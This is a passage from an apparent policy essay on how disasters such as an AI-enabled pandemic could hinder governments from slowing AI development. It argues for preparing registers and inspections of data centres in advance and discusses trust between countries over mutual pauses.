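All these replies require competent governments, and a disaster might make governments less competent. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how world events and changes in AI could make it harder for governments to restrain AI even if they wanted to. A severe pandemic made with AI could have this effect. Officials would be busy with hospitals and food supplies and might depend on AI companies to replace sick workers, and inspectors could hardly travel. Such damage would raise the later risk of misalignment with or without a slowdown, and would also make a slowdown less likely.

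However, governments took on enormous powers during COVID-19. A disaster might also slow AI without any new law. A few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a pandemic that closed their factories would delay the next generation of models. But the pandemic would probably interrupt safety research too, and development would recover as the factories reopened.

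The best protection is to prepare the means of slowing down in advance. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of frontier developers, warned that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development. A government with a register of large data centres and a tested way of inspecting them could impose a cap within weeks of a disaster. If it had to develop these after the disaster, the public might lose interest while it was still hiring inspectors.

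Trust between countries is harder to build in advance. In Gan's model, the largest reductions in risk come from long pauses that both countries observe. Such pauses would be very hard to negotiate after investigators had traced an attack to China. A severe accident is less likely than an attack, but it could give both governments a reason to cooperate.
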